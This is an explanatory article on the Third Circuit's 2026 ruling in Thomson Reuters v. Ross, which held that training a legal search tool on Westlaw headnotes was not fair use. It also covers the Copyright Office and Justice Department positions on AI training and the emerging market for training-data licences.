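# Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the policy debate over AI training data

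## What did the courts decide in Thomson Reuters v. Ross?

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is a US copyright case about the data used to train an AI search tool. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription database in which lawyers look up court decisions. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since shut down, trained a competing search engine partly on short summaries written by Westlaw's editors. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects those summaries and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether training an AI system on protected text can be fair use.

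Fair use is the rule, in section 107 of the US Copyright Act, that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The statute gives examples, such as criticism, teaching and research, but no closed list. Courts decide case by case, weighing four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A court asks whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's.
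2. **The nature of the work.** Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a table of facts.
3. **The amount taken**, in quantity and in importance.
4. **The effect on the market for the work.** The main worry is substitution, where customers buy the copier's product instead of the owner's.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, so a defendant can win two of the four and still lose, as Ross did in the trial court.

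### From headnote to search result

Westlaw's summaries, called headnotes, each state one point of law from a judicial opinion. They appear above the opinion and link to the passages they summarise. Anyone may copy the opinions, and Thomson Reuters claims no right in them. Its editors write the headnotes, following detailed instructions. Circuit Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described several of these in the Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. A headnote should stay within 800 characters where possible and make sense to a reader who does not have the opinion. Editors should also generally follow the court's own language, and much of the argument over whether headnotes deserve protection stems from that instruction.

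Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition built around IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain English instead of stringing keywords together. Ross had about ten million judicial opinions to search, but it lacked legal questions matched to good and bad answers, from which a program could learn. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. This account comes from the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, as reproduced in William Patry's *Westlaw and AI* (2025). Ross then turned to a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the memos' questions.

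To illustrate how the process worked, suppose a headnote reads, "A landlord who accepts late rent without objection may waive the right to evict for lateness."

1. A drafter turns the headnote into a question: does a landlord who accepts late rent without objection waive the right to evict for lateness?
2. Under the question the drafter sets four to six passages from real judicial opinions and grades each one. A "great" passage answers the question completely, a "good" one mostly, a "topical" one somewhat, and an "irrelevant" one not at all. Every memo needs at least one of each. Most often the "great" passage was the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
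3. Ross converts the memo into a machine-readable form and trains its program on it, along with thousands of others. The program picks up patterns in which passages respond well to which questions.
4. Months later a customer asks about late rent in words of their own. The program searches the ten million opinions and returns the passages that fit best.

Ross's program shows customers only the words of judges. It displays no headnotes and composes no text. But Westlaw's editors had supplied the wording of the questions in the program's training memos and, in many memos, the pointer to the best answer. Much of the fair-use dispute is about whether to judge copying that customers never see by what they do see or by the purpose of the copying.

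### The trial judge changes his mind

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, heard the case as a visiting trial judge in Delaware. He wrote two main opinions, and the second undid much of the first.

In the first decision, the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), Bibas largely refused both sides summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial when no important fact is in dispute. He found that too many facts were disputed. He thought fair use depended on what the program had done with the headnotes. If it had only analysed patterns of language to find the right judicial passages, the copying was a step towards something new, and courts had excused such "intermediate copying" in earlier software cases. If Ross had used the editors' text to get a machine to reproduce the editors' drafting, those cases would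 not help Ross. The two sides disagreed about which had happened, so Bibas left the question to a jury. He also left open whether the headnotes were original. As the law firm MSK explains, he then believed that this depended on how far they overlapped with the opinions they summarised.

No jury heard the case. Bibas postponed the trial in August 2024, invited new motions, and on 11 February 2025 ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of the questions he had left open.

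Bibas first considered whether the headnotes had been copied. An expert for Ross had stated that one batch of memo questions, corresponding to 2,830 headnotes, closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the text of the judges' opinions. Bibas himself compared each question in the batch with its headnote and the underlying opinion. For 2,243 headnotes, he found that the question resembled the headnote so closely, and the opinion so little, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He did not decide the other 587.

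Bibas had also changed his view of originality. The Supreme Court's test, from a 1991 case about a telephone directory, requires only a minimal "creative spark". In his 2025 District of Delaware opinion, Bibas compared an editor to a sculptor, who creates by choosing what to cut away. On that view, even a headnote that quotes a judge word for word can be original, because an editor chose those words from a long opinion. He then rejected Ross's remaining defences, writing that none of them "holds water" (quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit).

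On fair use the factors split evenly:

| Factor | Counted for | Bibas's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | Ross sold a rival research tool, and its use had no different purpose or character |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Headnotes are original but "not that creative" |
| Amount taken | Ross | Ross did not make the headnotes available to the public |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to compete with Westlaw by building a substitute |

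Bibas gave the most weight to the effect on the market and little to the nature of the work. On the purpose of Ross's use, he observed that its tool "spits back relevant judicial opinions that have already been written", a line highlighted by the law firm Finnegan. He thought this resembled how Westlaw uses headnotes to return a list of cases. The software precedents no longer helped Ross, because the defendants in those cases had to copy computer code to reach functional parts that copyright does not cover. Ross did not need to copy, since it could have paid lawyers to write the questions from scratch.

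The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the ruling on transformation puzzling because the tool's output did not replicate the headnotes. The objection has some force, since copyright protects expression and none of the editors' expression reached Ross's customers. But it holds only if a court judges the purpose of the copying by the tool's output. Bibas judged it by the business the copying served, and by that measure the two companies were doing much the same thing.

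### The appeal

The 2025 judgment was partial, so Ross needed permission to appeal before the rest of the case ended. In May 2025, Bibas stood by his ruling but supported early review, and on 17 June the Third Circuit agreed to hear the appeal, according to Law360's *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025).

In its opening brief, ROSS Intelligence (2025) argued that headnotes are not original works and that, in any case, it had taken an insubstantial share of them to build something new. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reported Ross's claim that the use had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice. Ross did not contest that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their actions. The panel of Judges Montgomery-Reeves, Restrepo and Bove ruled against Ross on the two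 remaining questions, originality and fair use, in what the opinion calls "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

The panel assessed originality by looking at how an editor decides which legal point to cover, which facts and how much of the reasoning to include, and how to put the point briefly and accurately. Each headnote also had to make sense without the opinion or the other headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the conclusion that these decisions show the "requisite minimal 'creative spark'", a low standard that does not require literary merit.

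On transformation, the panel conceded slightly more to Ross than Bibas had. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that using headnotes to train a program "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Ross trained the program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform", and Westlaw is also a legal-research platform, so the use was "minimally transformative at best". The panel treated training as a stage in making a product, not as a purpose in itself, and asked what the product was for. Ross had weakened its position at oral argument by conceding that "at some level" the two products are the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the same headnotes.

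**Amount.** ROSS Intelligence had argued that it used only "an insubstantial percentage" of Westlaw's headnotes. That argument works best if the protected work is Westlaw as a whole. If each headnote is a separate work, the contractors took most or all of the works they copied, which is presumably why Ross worked so hard in its brief to deny that a single headnote is a work. The argument failed, and Justia's summary of the ruling, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), lists "substantial copying" among the grounds for rejecting fair use. Bibas had decided this factor in Ross's favor.

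The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw was unusually direct. Ross's advertisements compared it with Westlaw, its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's, and its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute. Some law firms did switch from Westlaw to Ross, so Ross could not easily argue, as copyright defendants often can, that the harm was speculative. The panel found harm to the value of the headnotes and to their potential markets, which bears on lost licence fees as well as lost subscribers.

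### Why a recent fair-use win did not save Ross

Ross's main hope on appeal was *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the same court had decided in April 2026. ASTM is a non-profit that publishes technical standards, which legislatures often write into law by reference. UpCodes runs a searchable online database of building codes. It posted ASTM standards that are referred to in the International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places have adopted. ASTM sued. In an opinion by Judge Restrepo (2026), the Third Circuit held that UpCodes had probably made fair use of the standards, even though it had copied them whole.

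The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning on all four fair use factors. The court found that UpCodes had a transformative purpose, telling people what the law is, which outweighed any commercial motive. The standards were factual, and their adoption into law moved them even further from the core of what copyright protects. Copying the whole text was reasonable because the building code incorporated all of it. In *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*, the law firm Reed Smith judged the market harm factor about even, leaning slightly towards UpCodes. It also warned against reading the decision as approval of AI training.

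The Third Circuit ordered both sides in the Ross appeal to brief the effect of the *UpCodes* ruling. LawNext's *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026) described how differently they read it. At oral argument on 11 June, Ross's lawyer opened by telling the judges that *UpCodes* called for summary reversal. The transcript (Third Circuit, 2026) also records a warning that the trial ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". Ross argued that *UpCodes* showed that wholesale copying for a new and useful purpose can be fair. Thomson Reuters (2026) answered that UpCodes had copied the law, whereas Ross had copied lawyers' analysis of the law to build a competing product.

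The findings in the two cases support the distinction. UpCodes had a different purpose from ASTM's, while Ross's was highly similar to Westlaw's. Any commercial motive at UpCodes was secondary to a public one, but the panel found Ross's use highly commercial. ASTM had little evidence of lost sales, while Thomson Reuters could point to firms that had switched. The procedure also differed. *UpCodes* concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court only had to decide who was likely to win, on a thin record. In Ross's case, it reviewed a summary judgment on undisputed evidence. Judge Restrepo sat on both panels.

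### Do headnotes merge with the law?

The sharpest criticism of the ruling concerns originality more than AI. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways, or only one, to express the idea behind it, because protecting the words would protect the idea too. Critics argue that a rule of law can be stated accurately in only so many ways, and that a headnote editor who must be brief, accurate and close to the judge's language has hardly any choice of wording. Owning the headnote would then, in effect, mean owning a statement of the law. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), filed by a group of legal-technology firms, made this argument to the court. Ross made a related complaint, that a judge's sentence should not become private property just because an editor has copied it from the opinion.

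The panel was not persuaded. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work widely read, responded within days. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), he wrote that the court "gets merger wrong" and does fair use a disservice.

The court's account of editorial choice is the answer to the merger defence. If two competent editors could pick different points from the same opinion, include different facts and word the result differently, the idea has more than one expression and there is no merger. Bibas had rejected the defence in 2025 because a point of law can be put in many ways. This seems right for a headnote that condenses three pages into two sentences. It is weaker for one that restates a one-line rule in nearly the judge's words, where the editor's main choice was to select that line. The 2,243 headnotes in the judgment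 are a favourable sample for Thomson Reuters in this respect, because Bibas had chosen those whose matching memo questions looked least like the opinions.

### Does the reasoning reach generative AI?

Ross's tool found text but did not write any. Most of the large copyright suits over AI concern generative models, which produce new text or images, and lawyers disagree about how far the case applies to those suits.

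Bibas noted that the case before him involved only non-generative AI, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. Perkins Coie's *Fair Use Defense Failed in Thomson Reuters v. Ross* therefore concluded in 2025 that the legal position of generative tools remained unclear. Judge Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system created no new expression.

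The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reads the appeal ruling more broadly in Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The ruling's treatment of training as an intermediate step best supports this reading. AI companies often argue that training is transformative by nature because a model extracts patterns from a work and does not republish it. Ross made the same argument with better facts than most, since its product could not have reproduced a headnote for a customer. If the argument fails for a tool like that, it may be harder to make for a company whose model can imitate or repeat its training text.

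The panel found little transformation because Ross's product did the same job as Westlaw, but a general-purpose chatbot does many jobs that no single book or article does. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on Anthropic's and Meta's use of books, and both called the training of generative models highly transformative. The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, where many of the main generative AI cases are pending.

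So the ruling probably poses the most risk to products that compete with the works they were trained on, whether or not they generate text. A chatbot trained on headnotes and sold to lawyers for legal research would face most of the legal problems Ross did, while one trained on novels and used to write code would face few of them, at least on whether it substitutes for the originals.

Ross is still contesting the decision. On 7 October it asked for an extension until 3 November to seek rehearing en banc, by the full court rather than a three-judge panel. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters did not object. Ross has since filed its request, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Ross had earlier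 pointed the judges to a Justice Department statement on AI training, which Thomson Reuters said did not support Ross. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a decision on rehearing or a petition to the Supreme Court.

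## What do the Copyright Office and the Justice Department say about AI training?

Two federal documents address whether AI training is fair use. One is the Justice Department statement that Ross cited on appeal, and the other is a report by the US Copyright Office, the part of the Library of Congress that registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. Both agencies think training a large general-purpose model is often transformative. They disagree about harm to authors' markets and about whether a court should judge training separately from what the model produces.

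The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) addresses AI training more fully than the Justice Department does. The Office published it in May after an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments. It covers only generative AI, not search tools like Ross's, though it does draw on the Ross case.

### Which steps copy protected works?

A developer needs a fair use defence only for acts that would otherwise infringe. The Office found possible infringement at five stages:

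1. **Collecting data.** Developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert their formats and make filtered subsets. Each step creates copies, and deleting them later does not undo the infringement.
2. **Training.** Developers copy the dataset to fast storage, and the training software makes temporary copies as it feeds works to the model in batches. Whether the temporary copies last long enough to infringe depends on the hardware and software.
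3. **The finished model.** A model stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights. One image model, prompted only with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a near-identical copy of a portrait in its training data. The Office reasoned that the portrait must exist in some form in the weights, so copying the weights may infringe too, even for a company that had no part in the training.
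4. **Retrieval.** Some products look up documents when a user asks a question and pass them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. That involves copying the documents again.
5. **Outputs.** Users have obtained near-exact copies of film stills, cartoon characters and news stories. The Office left liability for outputs to a later report.

Collecting data and training on it nearly always involve copying. The weights contain copies only of works the model has memorised, and a copyright owner has to show that the model memorised each work.

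### How the Office weighs the four factors

On the purpose of the use, the Office concluded that training a general model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". It gave the example of a model trained on copies of *The Big Sleep* that can translate emails and correct grammar, which is far from what a detective novel is for. But the Office treats transformation as a matter of degree that depends on how a company deploys the model:

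| What the model does | How transformative the Office considers the training |
|---|---|
| Moderates online content, after training on posts, articles and books | Highly, because the task does not substitute for those works |
| Removes distortion from sound recordings | More so than generating new recordings |
| Generates new sound recordings, after training on existing ones | "At best, modestly transformative", because both serve listeners' wish for entertainment |
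| Generates characters from an animated series, after extra training on its images | Hardly at all, unless the series is itself the target of comment or parody |

The Office rejected two common arguments that training is transformative by nature. Anthropic and Google had argued that training only extracts statistical patterns and so has nothing to do with a work's expression. The Office answered that language models absorb how authors choose and arrange words, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". Other commenters compared training with human learning. The Office replied that a student may not copy every book in the library to learn from them, and that no student can write at superhuman speed and scale. The library example is a good answer to a developer that took its books without paying, but a weaker one to a developer that bought a copy of each.

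The Copyright Office judges whether a use is commercial by the use itself, not by the kind of organisation behind it. A non-profit that sells access to a dataset is acting commercially, while a company that trains a model only to publish a research paper may not be. The Office also says that knowingly using pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question.

The nature of the works usually matters less, though it weighs more heavily against developers who train on novels or unpublished material than against those who train on computer code. The amount taken also counts against developers, who normally copy whole works. Courts excused Google for scanning whole books because a search engine for books cannot work otherwise. A generative model does not need any particular book, but it may need whole works in enormous numbers. The Office therefore thought that copying entire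 works could be reasonable if the purpose is transformative, especially if the developer prevents the model from reproducing them.

The Office cited Bibas's 2025 ruling only for his finding that the amount taken favoured Ross and his refusal to extend the software precedents to Ross's copying. It did not cite him on market harm, which mattered most to his decision. The appeal has since undermined the finding on the amount taken.

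The Copyright Office expects some training to be fair use and some not. It considers fair use most likely for non-commercial research or analysis that does not allow parts of the works to reappear in the outputs. It considers fair use least likely for copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted, competing content when licences are reasonably available. Because this second example combines several faults, it gives little guidance on a company that bought its books, or one that could not have obtained a licence. Ross would fit neither example, since its tool competed with Westlaw but reproduced no headnotes.

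The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. It opposed a compulsory licence, which could take years to design and would fix rates that might be hard to change. If voluntary deals fail for particular kinds of work, it said Congress should consider extended collective licensing, which lets owners opt out. It did not favour a general exception letting developers train on any work unless the owner objected, because copyright normally requires consent first. The Office also encouraged the Justice Department to explain how antitrust law applies when owners license their works collectively.

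### The theory of market dilution

The most disputed part of the report concerns the fourth factor. Courts have long counted sales lost to copies of a work. The Office added market dilution, the idea that AI-made works can harm the market for human works even when no output copies any of them. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

The Office's own example is romance fiction. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones on which the model was trained. Dilution can also work through shared royalties. Suppose a streaming service divides $1 million a month among musicians in proportion to plays:

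- Human musicians' songs receive all 100 million plays, so each play earns one cent.
- AI-made tracks then attract a further 25 million plays. The same $1 million now has to cover 125 million plays, and each earns 0.8 cents.
- A musician whose songs are as popular as before loses a fifth of their income from the service, though no AI track copied any of them.

The Office offered one real case, in which prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician in 2024 over a scheme that collected more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case shows that AI can produce enough music to drain a royalty pool, but it is weak evidence for the theory because the royalties came from fraudulent streams, not from listeners who preferred AI music.

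The main legal argument for dilution is the wording of the statute, which requires courts to consider the "effect of the use upon the potential market" for a work. The Office saw no reason to limit this to the effect of copies. Courts also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, which helps authors because no single novel makes much difference to a model trained on millions of texts.

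Opponents, including Meta, told the Office that the fourth factor protects a work against substitutes for it, not against new works of the same type. A romance novel by a human rival also takes sales from an author, and copyright offers no remedy if the rival copied nothing. The Office answered that AI can produce competing works at a speed and scale no human could match.

That answer doesn't settle whether the copying caused the harm. If a developer could build an equally good romance generator from licensed and out-of-copyright books, the flood of novels would come anyway, and the technology would cause the author's losses, not the copying of their book. So the theory seems strongest where a model writes well in a genre only because its developer copied protected works in that genre.

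### Two judges disagree

The two California rulings of June 2025 came within weeks of the Office's report. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train the Claude models. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, other authors sued over Meta's Llama models.

Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training use "transformative—spectacularly so", and Judge Vince Chhabria likewise called Meta's "highly transformative". Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use and did not excuse it as fair use, which led to a settlement.

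Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about dilution. Alsup rejected it as a matter of law. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since those children may grow up to write competing books. He held that copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition. Chhabria thought the comparison was wrong because teaching a child to write does not enable one person to produce countless books with little effort. He considered dilution a potentially winning argument in many cases, but the authors suing Meta had presented no meaningful evidence of it, and he ruled for Meta.

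Chhabria's discussion of dilution was therefore dicta, meaning remarks not needed for the result. Sag (2026) stressed this in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* and added that the judge had written "without the benefit of briefing" on the point. Neither case tested the theory against sales figures. An author relying on the theory would need evidence that AI-made books had cut sales of books like theirs.

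### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice backed OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). It submitted the statement to Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is overseeing the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, including that of the *New York Times*. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this appears to be the government's first brief in the AI training cases.

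The Department called the training of language models on written works "exceedingly transformative". It reasoned, in a passage Sag quotes at length, that OpenAI copies articles to "build an intelligent, interactive model", whereas writers publish them to "entertain or educate a reading audience". It relied on both California rulings for this conclusion, but criticized Chhabria's ruling over dilution, calling his treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) quotes that criticism.

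*United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), from a newsletter on AI copyright suits, describes the Justice Department's two objections to dilution. The Department argues that training and output are separate uses, so the effects of outputs have no bearing on whether training is fair. It also argues that an output that merely shares a genre with a protected work does not cause the kind of harm copyright law recognises.

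The objection about separate uses rests on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed it to a magazine. The Court ruled on the licence to the magazine, not the making of the portrait. The Department infers that courts should examine each use by itself. The Copyright Office agrees that different uses need separate consideration, but it also reads *Warhol* as requiring a court to look beyond the act of copying to its ultimate goal. Training, it wrote, "is rarely the ultimate purpose".

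This disagreement probably matters more than the one over romance novels. If a court judges training alone, almost any language model will look transformative, because turning text into weights is nothing like reading it. The court may reach different conclusions about a news chatbot and a grammar checker if it considers what each model is for, even if their developers trained them the same way.

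The Department also argued on policy grounds that requiring "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage", in a passage quoted in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI* (Albanese, 2026). It linked AI to national security and warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that the fees would act as subsidies for "old mainstream media companies".

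The Copyright Office had already considered the point about large companies, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others raised during its inquiry. The Office accepted that licensing is easier for companies with more money. But it noted that small developers also have to pay for computing power, which may cost them more than licences, and that they could offer copyright owners a share of revenue instead of an upfront payment. It thought antitrust law was the better remedy for an oligopoly.

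The Justice Department's national security argument is harder to fit into the fair use test. When the Supreme Court considered public benefits under the fourth factor, it asked whether they related to copyright's concern with new creative expression. The Department's argument that restricting training would hold back creative and scientific progress fits that concern better. Its arguments about security and foreign competition seem better suited to Congress.

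Sag agreed with most of the statement, and had made a similar argument against dilution in a brief to the Third Circuit in the Ross appeal. But Sag thought the Department should have explained better why licensing can work for millions of rights but not for billions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* points out that the Department defended training separately from generating outputs. The statement therefore does not excuse a model that reproduces news articles, which the *New York Times* says OpenAI's models have done.

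### The statement in the Ross appeal

Ross and Thomson Reuters disagreed over whether the statement helped Ross's appeal, and each side has a point. If training is a separate use, as the Department argues, Ross's copying looks much easier to defend. But the Department's reason for calling training transformative does not fit Ross's product. OpenAI's models do many things that a newspaper does not, whereas Ross used material from one legal research service to build another.

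The panel ruled four weeks after the Department filed its statement. It judged Ross's training by the product the training was for, an approach that is close to the Copyright Office's and hard to reconcile with the Department's. The panel did not need the dilution theory because Ross's tool was itself a substitute for Westlaw.

### What weight do the documents carry?

Neither document binds a court. Congress has assigned the Copyright Office to study and advise on copyright questions, and judges may follow its reasoning if they find it persuasive. The Office said it was not giving an opinion on specific cases. The Justice Department is not a party to the OpenAI litigation, but a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 517, lets it file a statement without the court's permission in any case that affects the interests of the United States. As Sag notes, Judge Stein remains free to ignore the statement.

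The two agencies have often worked together on such questions. The Office helped shape the government's briefs in *Warhol* and in *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about copied software code. This time, the Department's filing took key agencies by surprise, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report by Fischer and Flynn (2026).

The Copyright Office released its report as a "pre-publication version" in response to interest from Congress and others. It promised a final version in the near future, with no substantive changes expected. Sixteen months later, lawyers commenting on the Justice Department's statement still referred to the pre-publication text, which suggests that no final version had replaced it.

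The delay coincides with a fight over who runs the Office. In May 2025, a day after the report came out, the Trump administration tried to dismiss the head of the Office, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter. It had just removed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and named Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, as acting librarian. Perlmutter sued, arguing that Blanche had no valid appointment as librarian and could not remove her (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). Critics connected the dismissal with the report because of the timing, but the lawsuit is about who has the power to dismiss a Register.

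A federal appeals court in Washington let Perlmutter stay in office while the case continued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026) called the decision a rare loss for the administration in its efforts to fire officials. The Court wrote in its two-sentence order that the decision was "not a ruling on the merits". By then Blanche was acting attorney general and headed the Justice Department, which contradicted the Copyright Office's report two months later.

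The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove Perlmutter while her challenge proceeds, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. The report predates the attempted dismissal, so the outcome of her challenge should not affect its standing as the Office's advice in May 2025. But if Perlmutter loses, a new Register could rewrite the dilution section before issuing a final version, or withdraw the report.

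## Can AI training data be licensed, and do lost fees count as harm?

Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had cost it both subscribers and potential licensing revenue, as Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, reported from the June hearing. Few other copyright owners can name customers who left them for an AI company, so the claim about licensing matters more to them. The argument runs as follows:

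1. The fourth factor covers harm to a work's potential market, and owners sell licences as well as copies.
2. Some AI developers already pay for training data, so a market for training licences exists or probably will.
3. A developer that copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee.
4. If every developer did the same, nobody would buy a licence. The fourth factor therefore counts against fair use.

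Critics say the third step is circular. An owner loses a fee only if the law already requires the copier to get permission, which is the question the court has to answer. Suppose a reviewer quotes two lines of a novel, an ordinary fair use, and the publisher then starts selling quotation licences for $50 each. If a court counted the unpaid $50 as harm, publishers could undermine fair use simply by offering licences.

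The usual reply comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1994. Texaco's scientists had photocopied whole journal articles for their files. The judges acknowledged the danger of circular reasoning and counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already licensed photocopying through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees for many journals at once, so Texaco could easily have paid, and the court ruled against it.

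The same court added a second limit in 2006, in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*. A publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree a fee with the copyright owner. The court found the use transformative and refused to count the lost fee as harm, since an owner cannot prevent a transformative use by offering to license it. On this approach, whether lost training fees count depends largely on the first factor.

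### How the courts have treated lost fees

The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found the training highly transformative and then refused to count lost training fees as harm. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but called it "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Chhabria reasoned that counting the fees would be circular, because if fees for a transformative use counted, the copyright owner would win the fourth fair use factor every time.

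Bibas also changed his mind about the market for training data. In 2023 he doubted whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data, and he left the question to a jury. By 2025 he thought a potential market for "data to train legal AIs" was "obvious" (quoted in Sookman, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, 2025). He also faulted Ross for not producing enough evidence that there was no such market, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Because fair use is a defence, the copier has to prove it, so uncertainty about a future market hurts the copier.

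On appeal, the panel saw a "rapidly developing" market in licences to train AI on headnotes, as quoted in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). According to Mills, the judges noted that Thomson Reuters was training its own AI products on headnotes and did not treat the absence of licences to others as proof that no market existed. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, which filed a brief supporting copyright owners, had gone further, calling the market "established".

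Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, which looks like evidence against a market for licensing its headnotes. But an owner who refuses a competitor may still be willing to license to others. Sterne Kessler, in its account of the hearing, noted another answer, that Ross had shown there was a market by paying a third party, LegalEase, after the refusal. That answer is weaker because Ross paid for newly written memos, not for permission to use headnotes, so the payment shows only that legal training data had a price. Thomson Reuters' use of its own headnotes likewise shows that they are useful for training, not that it would sell them.

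Mills goes too far in reading the ruling as denying fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Summarising the court's reasons at the start of the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". The summary does not mention licences. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, so the panel had evidence of market harm without counting any licence fee. The circularity objection was also weak here, because the panel thought the use was barely transformative.

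The licensing finding therefore probably supported the result but wasn't necessary to it. A developer whose training a court considers highly transformative can still rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that most large developers also compete less directly with the copyright owners suing them than Ross did with Westlaw.

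Even so, the finding gives copyright owners a reason to sign licensing deals. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, argued in *The AI reckoning for publishers and platforms* (2025) that each new agreement strengthens publishers' case on the fourth fair use factor. The Copyright Clearance Center expects new deals and collective licences to make it harder for developers to prove that no market exists.

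The deals are imperfect evidence of a market for training licences, though. A developer may pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get a reliable feed of new articles, rather than for permission to train on existing ones. The blogger Posth argues that most of the reported agreements are access deals or commercial partnerships, not licences in the strict sense.

### Four ways to license training data

| Scheme | Who sets the price | Who is left out |
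|---|---|---|
| Direct deals | The owner and the developer | Owners too small to be worth a negotiation, and developers the owner refuses |
| Voluntary collective licences | A collecting body, in talks with developers | Owners who have not joined |
| Extended collective licensing | A collecting body, often with a tribunal for disputes | Owners who opt out, and in practice those the body cannot find to pay |
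| Compulsory licence | The government or a tribunal | No owner of a covered work, but none can refuse |

Direct deals have received the most attention. In Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, the total since mid-2023 is put at hundreds of millions of dollars, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to owners such as the Associated Press, News Corp and Reddit. Most contracts are secret, but some prices have become public:

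- Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal covers showing extracts to users as well as training.
- Meta agreed in 2026 to pay News Corp a reported maximum of $50 million a year.
- The academic publisher Wiley reported about $40 million in AI licensing revenue for the year to April 2025.
- HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in late 2024 at $5,000 per book for three years, with half going to the author.

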